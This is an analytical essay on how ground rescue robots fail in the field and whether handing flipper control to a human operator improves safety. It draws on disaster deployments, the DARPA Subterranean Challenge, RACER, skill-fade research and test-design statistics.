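Rescue robots often break down in ways that changing the flipper settings could not fix. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies covering 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) in rescue and military use. On average, the robots ran for 6 to 20 hours between failures. In one of the studies, half of the failures were in the effectors, the parts that move the robot or handle objects. In another, 54% were in the control system. Short radio range and too little bandwidth for video were also common causes of failure.

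If failures happen at random at those rates, a two-hour mission has a roughly 10% to 28% chance of at least one failure. Handing flipper control to the operator would help with few of these failures, and a radio failure would prevent the handover.

Human operators also make errors. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) classified 44 failures from 13 studies and found that slips were more common than mistakes among the human failures. A slip is a wrong action despite the right plan, such as raising the left flipper when the operator meant to raise the right, while a mistake is a wrong plan. Previewing the robot's posture before any flipper moves would probably catch many slips.

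In *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, Robin Murphy, who has worked on robot deployments at disasters since 2001, attributes more than half of failures in disasters and other unusual operations to human error. In the interview *How robots are changing disaster response and recovery*, Murphy counts 13 mission-ending failures in a review of 34 disasters and attributes about 51% of them to human error. Six of 13 would be 46% and seven would be 54%, so the percentage probably comes from a slightly different count. Murphy also traces the human error back to the designer, which makes it weak evidence against operators.

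These shares do not show whether a person would do better than a controller at a difficult obstacle. When people make every driving decision, all the driving errors are theirs, and their share of the failures depends on how often the hardware breaks. Murphy (2004) reports in *Trial by Fire* that the robots that searched the ruins of the World Trade Center in 2001 were all teleoperated, so none could hand over control to a person. The pattern can differ for a robot that works largely without a person at the controls. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz analysed reports from about 450 dives by the underwater robot Sentry and found that hardware failures were the most common.

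Human operators lost two tracked robots at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant while controlling them remotely. In October 2011, operators had to abandon Quince, a robot with flippers, inside the reactor 2 building after its communication cable snagged and the connection failed. In February 2017, a smaller robot known as Scorpion got stuck on debris inside the same reactor's containment vessel, and the plant's owner left it there. Neither loss followed a handover from an automatic controller. The losses show that human control does not guarantee that a robot can be recovered, but they do not show whether an automatic controller would have done better.

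### Takeovers in the Subterranean Challenge

In the Subterranean Challenge, team MARBLE's robots normally drove themselves, but a human supervisor could take over. The team came third in the final with two legged and two wheeled robots. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) lists every takeover.

| Robot | Purpose of the takeover | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
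| Legged | Enter a narrow cave corridor | 240 s | Succeeded |
| Legged | Get through fog in a tunnel | 598 s | Succeeded |
| Wheeled | Keep it from leaving the course | 24 s | Succeeded, but probably unnecessary |
| Legged | Walk down stairs | 200 s | Failed because of a poor radio link |
| Wheeled | Keep it from leaving the course | 21 s | Succeeded, but probably unnecessary |

The supervisor stepped in unasked all five times, and never because a planner had failed. The first two takeovers led to 8 of the team's 18 points, so they were very useful for the search. The five takeovers provide little evidence about safety, because none rescued a robot from a dangerous position.

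A manual fallback also offers little protection when its only operator is busy with another robot. In the accident that did happen, one of the legged robots slipped on a slick rock and fell at 39 minutes and 46 seconds, 22 seconds after the supervisor had begun driving the other one towards the stairs. Someone watching might not have prevented the fall, since people who walked through the course afterwards also slipped.

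In *Autonomous Multi-robot Exploration with Ground Vehicles in DARPA Subterranean Challenge Finals*, Bayer, Čížek and Faigl report a worse problem for the Prague team. A setup error cut off part of the laser data on one wheeled and two tracked robots, one of which had flippers. The supervisor had to drive all three manually because they could not continue properly on their own, not because a safety check had requested it. One person could not drive three robots at once, so the supervisor switched between them, and their average speeds were only 0.18 to 0.43 km/h. The count above assumes that an operator is free for each request, which can be false when a single fault in shared software affects a whole team of robots.

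One of the team's legged robots fell because its laser data had gaps and the software treated the unmeasured ground as passable. The developers had chosen this setting so that the robots would not give up too early. They expected closer measurements to correct any errors in time, but in this case the correction came too late. The supervisor still had radio contact with the fallen robot and started an automatic recovery routine, but it did not get the robot moving again. Requests for help cannot prevent this kind of accident, because ground that the software wrongly classes as passable does not trigger a request.

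After the competition, the same team sent three legged robots through the course without a supervisor. In 1,000 seconds they covered more than 500 metres and mapped 30.3% of the course, compared with 22.6% for all six ground robots in the hour-long final. The test was easier than the final because the team used only its most agile robots, placed the radio relays beforehand and did not search for objects. Two of the three robots developed faults. Still, the run shows that a group of robots can make progress without a supervisor.

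In the earlier rounds of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, Team MARBLE found that manual control was sometimes the only way to recover a robot and continue exploring, according to *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021). But operator errors made up a significant fraction of Team CERBERUS's mistakes in its first two events. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* attributes these errors to the pressure of the competition, the use of several computers to control different robots, and too little practice in unknown environments. The team improved its interface before the final.

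### A comparison with and without the operator

Robinson and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test. Two expert operators, each with about 100 earlier runs, worked with teams of three or four tracked and legged robots on three outdoor courses. In six half-hour runs, the operators could step in at any time. In six others, the robots explored alone and the operator only confirmed the objects they found. The robots did not request help in either condition. Safety observers followed the robots and could stop any that was about to cause damage.

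The teams found 90 of 96 objects with operators and 81 without. Robinson and colleagues counted two safety events with operators and three without, which they describe as a 34% reduction in the event rate. In one of the two events with an operator, a robot fell into a ditch.

Five events are far too few to support a conclusion. If the operators had no effect on safety, a split at least this favourable to them would occur half the time. The published intervals between events, 563 and 371 minutes of robot time, look about twice as long as they should be, because six half-hour runs with three or four robots contain only about 570 minutes of robot time. This discrepancy does not affect the comparison between the two conditions.

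One of the operators recalled an earlier run in a cave in which operators lost confidence in the autonomy and took manual control without being asked, causing robots to roll over and damaging hardware. A robot that requests help only after a failed safety check should lead to fewer unnecessary takeovers, but the operator could still make the same driving errors.

### Fast off-road vehicles

DARPA's RACER programme developed software for driving off-road at speed. Its largest vehicle, the RACER Heavy Platform, weighs 12 tons and runs on tracks, according to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024). It has no flippers, so an operator who took over would control its speed and steering.

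DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes the programme's last tests. In October 2025, army engineers used the Heavy Platform to demonstrate mine clearing. In November, soldiers sent the programme's smaller wheeled vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during an exercise. DARPA writes that the vehicles crossed complex terrain "without human intervention" in the autumn's tests, but does not report the distance per intervention or how a vehicle would request help.

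That statement is hard to use without the distance driven. Even 15 km without an intervention would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of one every 5 km.

*High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) uses a clearer method in tests of a full-size wheeled vehicle. A safety driver sits inside and takes over without being asked. The researchers record each trial as a success or a takeover, and each takeover counts against the software. This is a sensible way to test a controller on its own, but to test a fallback, they would also have to record what happened after the takeover. The results would not carry over directly to a remote operator, who cannot feel the vehicle tilt.

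In all of this field evidence, people either controlled the robot from the start or took over without a request triggered by a failed safety check. The evidence therefore doesn't give the operator's failure rate needed for the count.

### Skills that fade between requests

A good controller seldom hands over control, so its operator seldom sets the flippers by hand. Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that skills decline when people do not use them, yet an operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong and the task needs more skill than usual.

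A better controller asks the operator to take over less often, and the resulting loss of practice could cancel the gain in safety. Suppose an improved controller halves the requests from ten to five, but the operator now fails at 30% of them instead of 15%. On average, there are still 1.5 accidents after requests.

In a case from Murphy's work with drones, a pilot at the 2018 Kilauea eruption flew a model they had not used for over a month. It was night, the drone carried a new thermal camera, and there were power lines close to the small landing zone. Interference then made the drone change direction at random. Murphy lists the crew's rusty skills among several things that differed from normal operations. The pilot completed the mission, so the case illustrates the risk of lost skill without showing that it caused harm.

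In an interview with UST Media, Murphy warns that a rescue robot may sit unused for years, with nobody trained to use it when a disaster comes. Murphy says this happened in a couple of nuclear disasters.

Teams can schedule practice to counter this. Murphy recommends training for unusual and emergency conditions. She also recommends a warm-up area near the site, if time and space allow, where operators can refresh their skills before the mission. For flippers, the most useful exercise would probably start with the robot halted partway up an obstacle. Driving over whole obstacles manually also builds skill, but it does not teach an operator to work out an unfamiliar posture from the screen.

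Remote driving on roads shows that practice can help. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans, 2025) analysed more than 14,000 km driven by 25 trainee remote drivers, with a safety driver in each car. The safety drivers stepped in on their own judgement, and did so significantly less often as the trainees gained experience over their first 400 km. The study did not measure how quickly people forget. Trainers of rescue teams would do better to count handovers than distance, because a tracked robot moving at 0.4 m/s would need about 278 hours to cover 400 km.

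### Losing track of the robot

An operator can also keep their skills but not know what the robot is doing. In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do after the failure. People understood less when the system did more of the work, which Endsley and Kiris attribute mainly to people passively watching instead of actively processing information.

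Shared steering only partly prepares an operator to take full control. An operator who keeps driving knows the route, but may not know which flipper is carrying the robot's weight.

Halting the robot gives the operator more time, but this helps only if the missing information is available. The operator cannot see the ground now hidden under the robot without a replay of the approach, however long they look at the screen.

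Operators who can watch the robots do not always understand them. In the study by Robinson and colleagues, the operators reported that the robots' behaviour was not always clear, even when the mission went well. One wrongly predicted that the robots' chosen paths would leave too little time to cover the course. After watching the autonomous runs, the operators trusted the robots more and said they would intervene less.

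That may be right for exploration, but it could weaken protection against undetected errors. An attentive operator sometimes notices a danger the controller has missed and stops the robot without being prompted. If this prevented a third of the 0.9 undetected accidents in the example, the total would fall from 2.4 to 2.1. But an operator who assumes the robot will request help whenever it needs it may stop looking for such dangers. Training should therefore make clear that the ground may be unsafe even when the robot has not requested help.

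### A weak controller behind a good operator

Designers may also put less effort into a controller if they expect the operator to make up for its weaknesses. Team MARBLE relied on its supervisor in this way to find objects. Of the 11 visual objects the team scored, the supervisor found 5 in the robots' camera images after the automatic detectors missed them. But the robots passed six other objects that nobody reported. The supervisor had received information about three of these but missed them because of the high workload.

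The same habit would be more dangerous with flippers, where the robot can overturn if a warning is missed. In the example, the fallback prevents 2.5 accidents per 100 obstacles. If designers came to rely on it and accepted a controller that failed at 3.8% of the obstacles it judged safe, instead of 1%, the extra accidents would cancel that benefit. Handovers would not prevent them, because the robot would keep control at obstacles it judged safe.

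If developers report only the total number of accidents, improvements in the operator's performance could hide a decline in the controller's. Developers can guard against this by setting a safety target for the controller alone before adding the operator. They should also report accidents that happen after the controller asks the operator for help separately from those on ground it judged safe.

Testing the whole system would take about 900 obstacle crossings with the fallback and 900 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the accident rate from 4.9% to 2.4%. Testing operators only at positions where no preset passed would take far fewer trials, but it would not show whether the fallback had made the controller, or the person watching it, less reliable on the other 90 obstacles.
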